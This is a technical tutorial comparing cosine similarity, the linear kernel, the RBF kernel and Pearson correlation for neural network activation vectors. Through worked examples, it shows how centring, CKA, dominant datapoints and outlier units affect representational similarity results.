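# Comparing neural activation vectors with cosine similarity, the linear kernel, the RBF kernel and Pearson correlation

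## Activation vectors and the four similarity functions

An artificial neural network passes its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs one number, called its activation, for each input. The list of a layer's activations for one input is an activation vector. A layer with three units gives a vector of three numbers, and a layer of a large language model gives a vector of several thousand. Geometrically, the vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit, or an arrow from the origin to that point.

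A network's activations don't always come as a single vector. A layer in an image network often outputs a grid of numbers, which researchers flatten into one long list. A language model outputs a separate vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), so researchers have to choose how to represent a whole sentence as one vector. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) averaged over the tokens when they compared language models with image models, and found no strong signal when they used only the last token. Neuroscientists face the same choices with brain recordings, where each entry in the vector is the response of a neuron or a small volume of brain tissue. Much of the method described below comes from their field.

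Researchers measure how similarly a layer responds to a cat and a dog by computing a single number from the two activation vectors. Four functions are common: the dot product (also known as the linear kernel), cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Software often lets users choose among such functions. For example, *THINGSvision*, a Python toolbox for extracting activations, offers Euclidean distance, correlation, cosine and a radial basis function. The choice can matter a good deal, because which of two vectors is closer to a third can depend on the function used.

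### Rows, columns and two kinds of centring

Researchers usually stack the activation vectors for a set of inputs into an activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. Take three inputs, a, b and c, and a layer with three units:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each row is an activation vector, and each column is a unit profile, the activations of one unit across all the inputs. The same formula works on either. Comparing rows a and b measures how similar the layer's responses to two inputs are. Comparing the columns for units 1 and 2, which are (1, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 3), measures how much two units respond to the same inputs. These two mostly do, since their Pearson correlation is 0.87 and both peak on b. "We correlated the activations" can describe either operation. One method in the survey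 by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, compares columns by pairing each unit of one network with the unit of another network whose profile correlates with it most strongly. The four functions below compare rows.

A similar ambiguity affects centring, which means subtracting an average. Centring over inputs subtracts from each unit its average over all inputs. In the table those averages are 1.33, 3 and 3.67, so a becomes (−0.33, −1, −0.67). Subtracting the same three numbers from every row shifts all the points together, so the distances between them stay the same, but their angles as seen from the origin change.

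Centring over units subtracts from each activation vector the average of its own entries. The averages of a, b and c are 2, 4 and 2, so the centred vectors are (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 1, 0). Because the amount subtracted can differ between vectors, the distances between them can change as well as the angles. Centring over units uses only the vector itself, whereas centring over inputs depends on the other inputs in the set, so adding a fourth photograph would change all the vectors centred that way.

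The literature uses inconsistent names for centring over inputs. Klabunde and colleagues call it the mean-centring of columns, while *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes the result of the same operation as "row-centered". It is therefore safest to check which average a paper subtracts.

### Formulas and ranges

Let x and y be two activation vectors with p entries each. The norm ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. We write x̄ for the average of the entries of x.

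| Function | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear kernel | x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₚyₚ | unbounded |
| Cosine similarity | x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) | −1 to 1 |
| Pearson correlation | (x − x̄)·(y − ȳ) / (‖x − x̄‖ ‖y − ȳ‖) | −1 to 1 |
| RBF kernel | exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)) | above 0, up to 1 |

The linear kernel multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. It is large when the same units are strongly active for both inputs, zero when the vectors are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. It has no upper limit, so a value of 28 is hard to interpret without the values for other pairs.

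Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their norms, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* (2024) gives the range as 0 to 1, which is right only when no activation is negative. This is true after a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, but not for activations in general.

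Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's mean from its entries and then takes the cosine similarity. This mean is taken across the units in the layer, not across inputs for a single unit. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity are therefore equal when both vectors already have mean zero. Each is undefined when its denominator is zero, which happens for cosine similarity when either vector is all zeros and for Pearson correlation when all the entries of either vector are equal.

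The RBF kernel is computed from the distance between two vectors instead of their dot product. Identical vectors score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart, without ever reaching it. How fast it falls depends on the bandwidth σ, which the researcher has to set. The score is 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The median rule, a common way to choose σ, sets it to a fixed multiple of the median distance between the vectors compared.

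### Three vectors, two nearest neighbours

The functions give conflicting results even on the rows of the small table. The distance is √2 (about 1.41) from a to c, √14 (about 3.74) from a to b, and √18 (about 4.24) from b to c. Setting σ to the median distance, √14, gives σ² = 14. The scores are as follows:

| Pair | Linear kernel | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation | RBF kernel (σ² = 14) |
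|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 28 | 1 | 1 | 0.607 |
| a and c | 13 | 0.929 | 0.5 | 0.931 |
| b and c | 26 | 0.929 | 0.5 | 0.526 |

Input b is most similar to a under the linear kernel, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, but c is most similar under the RBF kernel.

The vector b is twice a, so the two point in the same direction, and their cosine similarity and Pearson correlation are both at their maximum. Their dot product is high because they share a direction and because b is long. The RBF kernel depends only on distance, and its value is higher for a and c than for a and b because c is closer to a. The vectors a and c have the same activation in unit 1 and differ by 1 in each of the other two units.

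Either answer can be right. If b is double a only because it comes from the same photograph with higher contrast, b is the better match. If the size of an activation measures how much of something the input contains, the doubling is a real difference and c is the better match. The formulas alone are not enough to tell which case holds, because that depends on the network and the question.

The nearest neighbour of a is b under both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, but c is much closer to a under cosine similarity. Its cosine similarity to a is 0.929, compared with 1 for b, while its Pearson correlation with a is only 0.5. All the entries are positive, so the three vectors point in broadly similar directions and their cosines are high. Pearson correlation centres each vector over its units, which removes this common part.

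Centring over inputs has a different effect. If it is done before computing cosine similarity, the score for a and b drops from 1 to −0.85, while a and c score 0.58, so c becomes the nearest neighbour of a under cosine similarity too. The phrase "cosine similarity of centred activations" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher names the kind of centring, because the nearest neighbour of a depends on it.

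### From pairs of inputs to pairs of networks

Researchers often want to compare two networks or two layers, not just two inputs. Directly comparing the two activation vectors for the same photograph generally fails, because unit 5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5 in another, and the networks may not even have the same number of units. Neuroscientists met this problem early, when they tried to match a model's units to brain recordings. It was a central motivation for *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which introduced the method of that name.

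The way round it is the similarity matrix, the table of similarities between every pair of inputs within one representation. (A representation, in this literature, is the whole set of activation vectors that a layer gives for a set of inputs.) For the example, the linear kernel gives

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 14 | 28 | 13 |
| b | 28 | 56 | 26 |
| c | 13 | 26 | 14 |

The table has one row and one column per input, so its size doesn't depend on the number of units. Researchers can compare the tables of any two networks that process the same inputs entry by entry, without working out which units correspond. *Representational geometry* calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick". Some researchers fill the table with distances instead of similarities, which changes little beyond the sign. The table is symmetric, so n inputs give n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs, which is three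 in the example and 499,500 for a thousand inputs.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the entries of two such matrices. It requires one function to fill each matrix and another to compare them. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the originators of RSA filled the matrices with Pearson correlations and compared them by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, also recommend comparing by rank, because there is seldom reason to expect distances in a brain and in a model to be linearly related. According to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), matrices are usually filled with cosine similarity or Pearson correlation, not the plain dot product. The function used to fill the matrices can strongly affect the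 result. If one matrix for a, b and c is filled with the linear kernel and another with the RBF kernel, the Spearman correlation between the two is −0.5. The activations are the same, so the disagreement comes entirely from the functions, though three pairs are too few to carry any statistical weight.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures the normalised overlap of two centred kernel matrices. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare networks. Let K and L be the similarity matrices of the two representations for n inputs, with the linear or the RBF kernel as the function. Let H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Multiplying a matrix by H on both sides makes all its rows and columns average zero. Then

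HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The result is the cosine similarity of the two matrices after each is centred and unrolled into one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1. With the linear kernel, centring the matrix is equivalent to centring the activations over inputs before computing the matrix.

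The linear version also has a second reading, which ties the rows of the activation matrix back to its columns. If X and Y are the two activation matrices, centred over inputs, then Kornblith and colleagues show that

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. The left-hand side compares the two tables of similarities between inputs. The right-hand side takes every unit profile in one network with every unit profile in the other, and adds up their squared dot products. The two totals are always equal, so a score built from pairs of inputs is also a score built from pairs of units.

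Neighbour overlap uses only the nearest neighbours of each input and ignores the rest of the similarity matrix. It is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in the first representation that are also among its k nearest in the second, averaged over all inputs. A score of 1 means every input has the same neighbours in both representations, and 0 means no input has any in common. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score also rises to 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with about a thousand inputs. Some researchers divide by the number of distinct inputs in the two neighbour lists combined instead of by k, which gives lower scores. For example, if 5 of 10 neighbours are shared, the overlap is 0.5 by the first rule and 0.33 by the second. In the three-vector example with k = 1, the dot product and the RBF kernel give the same nearest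 neighbour only for b, so comparing the representation with itself using these two functions gives an overlap of one third.

CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree even when both use the same similarity function. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case. Changing all the distances in one representation while preserving their order leaves every list of neighbours the same but can lower CKA. Huh and colleagues preferred neighbour overlap for much the same reason, because CKA also counts the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as their example of an orange and Bill Gates. Whether that is a fault depends on the question, since someone studying how a network arranges its broad categories needs the distant pairs too.

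Unrelated representations have an expected score above zero on both neighbour overlap and CKA. Gröger and colleagues show that their neighbour overlap averages k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, which is just under 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. The problem is worse for CKA, because its chance level rises with the ratio of units to inputs. In their calculation with random activations, linear CKA climbs towards 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, whatever the true relation between the representations. They propose measuring the chance score by shuffling the inputs of one network so that the pairs no longer match.

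### Invariance

An invariance of a score is a transformation of the activations that leaves the score unchanged. For example, if a score stays the same when every activation in a network is doubled, it is invariant to doubling, and nobody can use it to detect whether the activations have doubled. An invariance is useful for removing differences that do not matter, but it can also hide differences that do. RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap are computed from a similarity matrix, so they inherit the invariances of the function that fills it.

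An orthogonal transformation is a rotation or reflection of activation space, and it preserves norms, angles and distances. Reordering the units and flipping the sign of a unit are both examples. In the example space, a 90-degree rotation in the plane of units 1 and 2 changes a to (−2, 1, 3) and c to (−3, 1, 2). The first two entries of each vector change, but the dot product of the vectors is still 13 and their distance is still √2.

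A shift adds the same vector to the activations of every input. Adding (10, 0, 0) to all three rows changes a to (11, 2, 3), b to (12, 4, 6) and c to (11, 3, 2). The distances between the rows don't change, but the dot product of a and b rises from 28 to 158. Centring over inputs is a shift because it subtracts the average activation vector from every row, but centring over units is not, because it subtracts a different amount from each row.

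Uniform rescaling multiplies every activation of every input by the same positive number. Doubling the whole table turns a into (2, 4, 6) and c into (2, 6, 4), which doubles the distance between them but doesn't change the angle between them at the origin. In the original table, one of the inputs a and b has twice the activations of the other. A score can be unaffected by uniform rescaling and still be sensitive to this difference between inputs.

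Researchers disagree about which invariances a similarity score should have. Almost everyone accepts invariance to reordering the units, since their numbering is normally arbitrary. Maithra Raghu and colleagues, whom Klabunde and colleagues cite, argued for invariance to every invertible linear transformation, including those that stretch some directions and squeeze others, because the next layer of the network could undo any such change. Kornblith and colleagues objected, proving that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the activation vectors are linearly independent, a score with this invariance gives the same value for every such layer, whatever the layer has learned. They argued instead for invariance to orthogonal transformations and uniform rescaling, partly because rotating the activations doesn't change, on average, how training by gradient descent proceeds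 from the usual kind of random starting weights.

The theorem's conclusion is hard to avoid for wide layers. The argument for treating rotated representations as equivalent is weaker, because it assumes that no single axis has a meaning. Klabunde and colleagues mention word vectors whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating these vectors preserves the distances between them, but the axis that measured brightness then measures a mixture of properties.

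## The linear kernel: similarity that grows with vector length

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their norms and their cosine similarity:

x·y = ‖x‖ ‖y‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. In the three-vector example, a and c each have norm 3.74 and b has norm 7.48. The score for a and b is therefore 3.74 × 7.48 × 1 = 28, and the score for a and c is 3.74 × 3.74 × 0.929 = 13.

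Doubling one vector doubles its score with every other vector, so the scores have no upper limit. A vector can even score higher with another vector than with itself (a·a is 14, but a·b is 28). This happens whenever the part of y lying along x is longer than x, or ‖y‖ cos θ > ‖x‖. An input's score with itself is therefore a poor guide to what counts as a high score for that input. However, the longer vector of a pair always scores at least as high with itself as with the other (b·b is 56), so the largest entry in a similarity matrix is always on the diagonal.

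Length also affects which vectors are nearest neighbours. When a researcher ranks the neighbours of x, the factor ‖x‖ multiplies every score equally, so the order depends only on ‖y‖ cos θ for each candidate y. A candidate with norm 10 at 60 degrees to x ranks above one with norm 4 that points in the same direction as x, because 10 × 0.5 is more than 4 × 1. A few long vectors can therefore be the nearest neighbours of most inputs. In the example, b is the nearest neighbour of both a and c. The vector c makes the same angle with a as with b, but its score with b is twice as high.

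Centring over inputs changes which vectors are long and where they point, but length still affects the dot product. After centring, the dot product is −2.78 for a and b, −4.11 for b and c, and 1.22 for a and c. Input b, which was the most similar to both of the others, is now the least similar to both. Linear CKA includes this centring, so the relevant length there is an input's distance from the average activation vector.

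### When length is worth keeping

The best reason to keep length is that networks themselves compute with dot products. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) describe how a language model turns the text so far into a context vector h and stores a word vector w for every word in its vocabulary. The probability that a word comes next is proportional to exp(h·w). If h doubles in length without changing direction, the difference between any two words' scores h·w doubles too. This squares the odds between them, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. The ranking of the words stays the same, but the top word becomes more probable. Cosine similarity between context vectors misses this change because it ignores length.

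Vector length matters less where the network discards it. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *LastOPD* that the Qwen3 language models normalise the last layer's activations before passing them to their output layers. This step largely evens out the lengths, so a dot product between activations taken before it includes length differences that barely affect the output. It helps to check what the network does next with a vector before deciding whether its length means anything.

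### Dominant datapoints

In linear CKA, a long vector has influence far out of proportion to its length, because the score multiplies entries from two similarity matrices. Suppose one input lies ten times as far from the average as the others in both networks. Its entries with other inputs are about ten times as large as usual in each matrix, so their products are about a hundred times as large. Its diagonal entry is a hundred times as large in each matrix, so the product is 10,000 times the usual size. Among a thousand inputs, that one product is larger than the other 999 diagonal products combined.

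This matters for a well-known finding about image networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, computed linear CKA between every pair of layers in ResNets, a family of image networks with shortcut connections around their layers, and plotted the results as heatmaps. The heatmaps of very wide or very deep networks showed a large bright square, meaning that many consecutive layers had almost the same representation. The square also appeared in narrower networks when they were trained on less data. The researchers could delete some of the layers in the block with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that these layers may be redundant.

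They traced the block to the first principal component, the direction in activation space along which the inputs vary most. Linear CKA can be written in terms of such components:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here uᵢ lists the positions of all the inputs along the i-th component of the first representation, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ is the variance along that component. vⱼ and μⱼ are the same for the second representation. Because the variances are squared in the denominator, large components affect CKA out of proportion to their variance. Suppose two layers each have one component with half the variance and fifty more with 1% each. If the layers share the large component exactly and have nothing else in common, CKA is 0.25/0.255, or 0.98, even though half of the variance in each layer is unrelated to anything in the other.

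Removing the first component from the activations nearly eliminated the block. However, the component was the same throughout one network but quite different in another network with the same architecture and different random starting weights. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, explained this by projecting each image's activation vector onto the first component. Most of the projections were small, but a separate group of images, which they called dominant datapoints, had projections orders of magnitude above the median.

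The dominant datapoints in one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, all had blue backgrounds. In a second network that differed only in its random initialization, the dominant datapoints had white backgrounds. Their activation vectors were far longer than the typical vector in the same layers and pointed in similar directions. To test whether the background was responsible, the researchers filled a whole image with the colour of its top left pixel. In the first network, the plain blue image produced even larger activations than the original photograph, but a plain white image did not.

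When the researchers then left the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison, the block vanished in all three training runs of a 164-layer network. In one run, removing 1% was enough. The networks were unchanged, so the high similarity between the layers had depended on a small minority of the test images. The researchers could also remove the block by training with a penalty on any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of its variance. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

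The layers did pass along a strong signal about background colour, so the block is not an artefact of the measure. But the heatmap alone can't show whether the layers represent images in nearly the same way or only share a very strong response to blue backgrounds. The networks were also large for their training sets, and Nguyen and colleagues left open whether the pattern carries over to bigger and more varied data.

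### Does another function fix it?

An appendix to the same work repeats the analysis with cosine similarity and with the RBF kernel at six bandwidths, from 0.2 to 10 times the median distance. The heatmaps for a small network looked much the same with every function. Those for the wide and deep networks differed a good deal, and the linear kernel produced particularly strong blocks.

The similarity matrices of single layers show why. With the linear kernel, the scores between dominant datapoints are far larger than all the others. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but the dominant datapoints also share a direction, so they score high with each other and low with all other images. With the RBF kernel, a dominant datapoint has low similarity to every other image, including the other dominant ones, because their different lengths put them far apart. Only 14 of 128 sampled images were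 dominant in the wide network, and only 2 of 128 in the deep one.

Changing the function therefore only reduced the problem. Removing the dominant datapoints eliminated it for every function tried, along with most of the disagreement between the functions.

### Moving a single input

The dominant datapoints made layers look more alike. An outlier can also make two nearly identical representations look unrelated. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a representation and an exact copy of it, and then moved one activation vector in the copy farther and farther away. They proved that linear CKA between the two approaches

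(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / average squared norm) · √R

where n is the number of inputs and x is the original position of the moved vector, with norms measured after centring over inputs. R is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the variance occupies, which lies between 1 and the number of units. With 10,000 inputs, an x of typical length and an R of 100, the limit is about 0.001. The other 9,999 activation vectors are exactly where they were.

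This happens because, as the vector moves away, the contrast between it and the other vectors comes to dominate the copy's centred similarity matrix. The original matrix has no such contrast, so the two matrices have almost nothing in common.

Davari and colleagues also tried this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the last layer before the output of a nine-layer network. Moving one image's vector lowered linear CKA, but only when they moved it relatively far. Moving a whole class of images required a much smaller distance, and CKA fell quickly to zero. They moved the class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes, so one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved vectors with over 90% accuracy.

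Davari and colleagues also changed CKA through training, without moving activation vectors by hand. They retrained a network to keep its outputs while its CKA heatmap changed to a chosen pattern. The resulting heatmaps resembled a Christmas tree and a sword, and the network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. In another run, they trained for high CKA between all the layers without specifying how the network should achieve it. A plot of the last hidden layer showed that part of a single class had moved far away from everything else. However, both runs trained the network specifically to change its CKA values, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these transformations may not arise in many applications. They also say they don't mean to discredit linear CKA.

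Variation spread over all the inputs can have the same effect if only one of the representations has it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper limit on linear CKA for two representations that are identical except for strong random noise in one. The limit is roughly √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions that the noise-free representation occupies and n is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1.

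For ordinary image models, a single input probably doesn't often have much effect on linear CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) recomputed linear CKA on 500 random subsets of 10,000 images each, and the values were stable for every pair of models. With a narrow-bandwidth RBF kernel, they varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images per subset. If one photograph had controlled the linear scores, they would have changed sharply depending on whether a subset included it. The check is much weaker at detecting a group of dominant datapoints, because a type of image that makes up 2% of the data will make up about 2% of each random subset and can push the score the same way every time.

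A direct test is to remove the few per cent of inputs farthest from the average and compute the score again. Kolling (2023) proposed a finer tool, pointwise normalised kernel alignment, which gives each input its own similarity score and so shows whether two models differ on all inputs or only on some.

### Very large activations in language models

In language models, the problem often starts with a few units. A unit with fifty times the usual activation adds a term 2,500 times the usual size to the dot product. Centring over inputs generally doesn't remove such a unit's influence, because its activation varies between tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the outliers occur in a few fixed units, mostly at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. A few inputs are therefore extreme in a few units, much as the blue photographs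 were along one component.

Yang and colleagues encountered this problem while training a small Qwen3 model to imitate a larger one. To find which layers corresponded, they computed linear CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other on 200 texts. The average between the middle layers was 0.98, and the score varied little from pair to pair. Yet the small model scored 24.5% on a mathematics test, while the larger one scored 82.9%. In the five models they surveyed, the largest unit had an average activation 32 to 83 times that of the median unit. When they removed the top 1% of units from each model (20 out of 2,048 in the small one), the best matches moved closer to the pairing expected from depth, but the match between the last layers remained weak, at 0.38.

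However, the large units also carry useful information. When Yang and colleagues masked them out of the signal that the small model was learning to imitate, its final score on the mathematics test fell from 11.3% to 5.6%. CKA computed without these units also didn't track ability. Of two trained versions of the small model, the one that scored 5.55 points higher was slightly less similar to the larger model (0.546 against 0.570).

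The size of the problem varies both between and within models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In models with very large activations, one or two components held 50–90% of the variance, while the other models needed hundreds of components to reach the same share. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that a single unit held 32% of the variance across content tokens in Llama-3.1, but that no unit dominated in this way at the token where the researchers read off the model's decisions. An outlier check on one set of tokens may therefore not hold for another. Dividing by the norms, as cosine similarity does, does not solve the problem, because a very large unit dominates the norms too.

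### Other inner products

All of this depends on the scale on which each unit's activation is measured. The plain dot product gives every unit a weight of 1, which makes sense only if an activation of 3 in one unit is comparable with an activation of 3 in another. Often nothing in the network guarantees that. If someone doubles the activation of unit 2 for every input and halves the next layer's weights on that unit, the network's output stays exactly the same. But in the three-vector example, the score of b with a rises from 28 to 52 while its score with c rises from 26 to 62, so the nearest neighbour of b changes from a to c.

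More generally, one can multiply every activation vector by an invertible matrix D and let the next layer undo it. The dot product of the new vectors is

(Dx)·(Dy) = xᵀMy, with M = DᵀD

so each choice of D amounts to a different way of scoring the original vectors. Any symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive score with itself defines what mathematicians call an inner product. The plain dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix. Other choices can weight the units differently or count products between different units.

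Cain (2026) measured how much this can matter in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. Cain trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, transformed its hidden layer by an invertible matrix and corrected the output weights to match. All the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two inputs changed by 0.13 on average. The overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after was 0.72. This overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. About 8.4 of the 10 neighbours therefore stayed the same, so about 16% changed, rather than the roughly 28% that Cain reports.

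Park and colleagues showed that the same freedom exists at the output of a language model. The model's probabilities depend only on h·w, the product of a context vector h and a word vector w. If every w becomes Aw and every h becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀh, for any invertible matrix A, all these products stay the same. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is also the same for every choice of A. The product of two word vectors, or of two context vectors, therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of A.

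To settle the choice they brought in meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Their causal inner product is one under which the directions for any two such concepts are at right angles. To find it, they assumed that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept says nothing about a separable one: learning that a word is French doesn't reveal whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

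⟨w₁, w₂⟩ = w₁ᵀ Cov(w)⁻¹ w₂

where Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the vocabulary. Using it is equivalent to whitening the word vectors, which means rescaling the space until they vary equally in all directions, and then taking the plain dot product. The argument doesn't quite single out this formula. For vectors with d entries it leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so.

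The formula applies to word vectors. For context vectors, which are activation vectors, the matching inner product is h₁ᵀ Cov(w) h₂, without the inverse. Since h·w is the score that a context gives to a word, h₁ᵀ Cov(w) h₂ is the covariance, over the whole vocabulary, between the scores from the two contexts. Two contexts are similar if the same words score highly in both. A direction that has no effect on the relative scores of words contributes nothing to this inner product, however large the activations along it. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes experiments with both this geometry and the ordinary one.

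Park and colleagues tested their inner product on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and took the results as evidence that it respects the structure of language. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) found the same right angles practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, and whitening can push them further that way. This weakens the right angles as evidence, but whitening may still be useful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports an attempt to break word vectors down into interpretable features with and without whitening. The features found without it had no coherent meaning.

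Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, draw the more general lesson from the dispute that an inner product is an extra assumption. They argue that researchers should state which one they use and which changes to the activations they regard as mere redescription. The range of such changes depends on where in the network the vectors come from. An attention head, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens to draw on, multiplies "query" vectors by "key" vectors. In the standard design, transforming the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these products unchanged, so the model's computation does not determine a fixed inner product between two keys. This transformation does not affect the main activation vectors that pass from layer to layer.

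The plain dot product has a reasonable defence: training produces one actual network, and the lengths and angles of its activations are facts about that network. Kornblith and colleagues' argument about gradient descent supports this defence, since it covers rotations of the activations but not arbitrary stretching. Yao and colleagues accept that such measurements are legitimate, but say that anyone who wants to generalise from them should first show that the geometry is stable across training runs. The dominant datapoints would have failed that test, because a new random start changed the favoured background from blue to white.

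## Cosine similarity: direction without length

Because cosine similarity divides the dot product by both norms, multiplying either vector by a positive number leaves the score unchanged:

cos(αx, βy) = cos(x, y) for any α > 0 and β > 0

Cosine similarity stays the same even when the two vectors are multiplied by different positive numbers, which is a stronger property than invariance to multiplying both by the same number. A vector therefore can't be the nearest neighbour of most inputs just because it is long.

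Cosine similarity also discards any information carried by a vector's length. The vector (0.001, 0.002, 0.003) has a cosine similarity of 1 with a, although a layer that outputs it has barely responded to its input. If activations that small are mostly noise, the noise counts as much as a strong response. A language model's confidence rises when its context vector gets longer, and cosine similarity does not reflect that change.

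The effect of ignoring length can vary between layers of the same network. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares the dot product with cosine similarity in sparse autoencoders, which break activation vectors down into a few learned directions called features. In the language model Qwen3-8B, cosine similarity predicted a feature's causal effect better than the dot product did in 33–44% of cases at layer 9 and 67–78% at layer 27. The proposed explanation is that the model's normalisation steps make length progressively less meaningful in deeper layers.

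### The choice of origin

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows drawn from the origin, so it changes when the origin moves. Adding (5, 0, 0) to all three vectors of the running example gives (6, 2, 3), (7, 4, 6) and (6, 3, 2):

| Pair | Cosine before the shift | Cosine after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0.967 |
| a and c | 0.929 | 0.980 |
| b and c | 0.929 | 0.938 |

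The nearest neighbour of a flips from b to c, even though the distances between the vectors are the same as before.

A shift like this often makes no difference to the network. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant to each result, changing those constants can cancel the shift exactly. The origin is then no more meaningful than any other point. The origin is more meaningful after a ReLU, where an activation of zero means the unit is off.

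A large shift pushes all the cosines towards 1. With (100, 0, 0) added instead, a and b score 0.9994 and a and c score 0.9999. When the shift s is much longer than the vectors themselves, the cosine is approximately

1 − d² / (2‖s‖²)

where d is the distance between the two vectors, measured at right angles to s. Cosine similarity has then become a measure of distance, squeezed into a tiny range just below 1.

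### What unrelated vectors score

Real activation vectors often contain a large shared part, which works like such a shift. Let μ be the average activation vector over all inputs, and write two activation vectors as x = μ + u and y = μ + v. Their dot product is

x·y = ‖μ‖² + μ·u + μ·v + u·v

For unrelated inputs the last three terms average zero, which leaves ‖μ‖². The squared norm of each vector averages ‖μ‖² + s², where s² is the total variance around the mean (the variances of all the units added together). If the norms don't vary too much, the cosine similarity of two unrelated inputs is therefore close to

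‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + s²)

This is 0.5 when the mean vector is as long as the typical deviation from it (‖μ‖ = s), 0.8 when it is twice as long, and 0.99 when it is ten times as long.

The formula holds up well on real models. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, ran 7,735 programs through three models trained on code. For each layer they computed the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs, and also the norm of the mean vector divided by the average norm. The square of that ratio is approximately ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + s²), so it should match the average cosine:

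| Model | Average cosine of random pairs, range over layers | Squared ratio, range over layers |
|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama | 0.74–0.97 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.84–0.95 | 0.85–0.94 |

Nearly all the similarity between two random programs in these models comes from the common mean.

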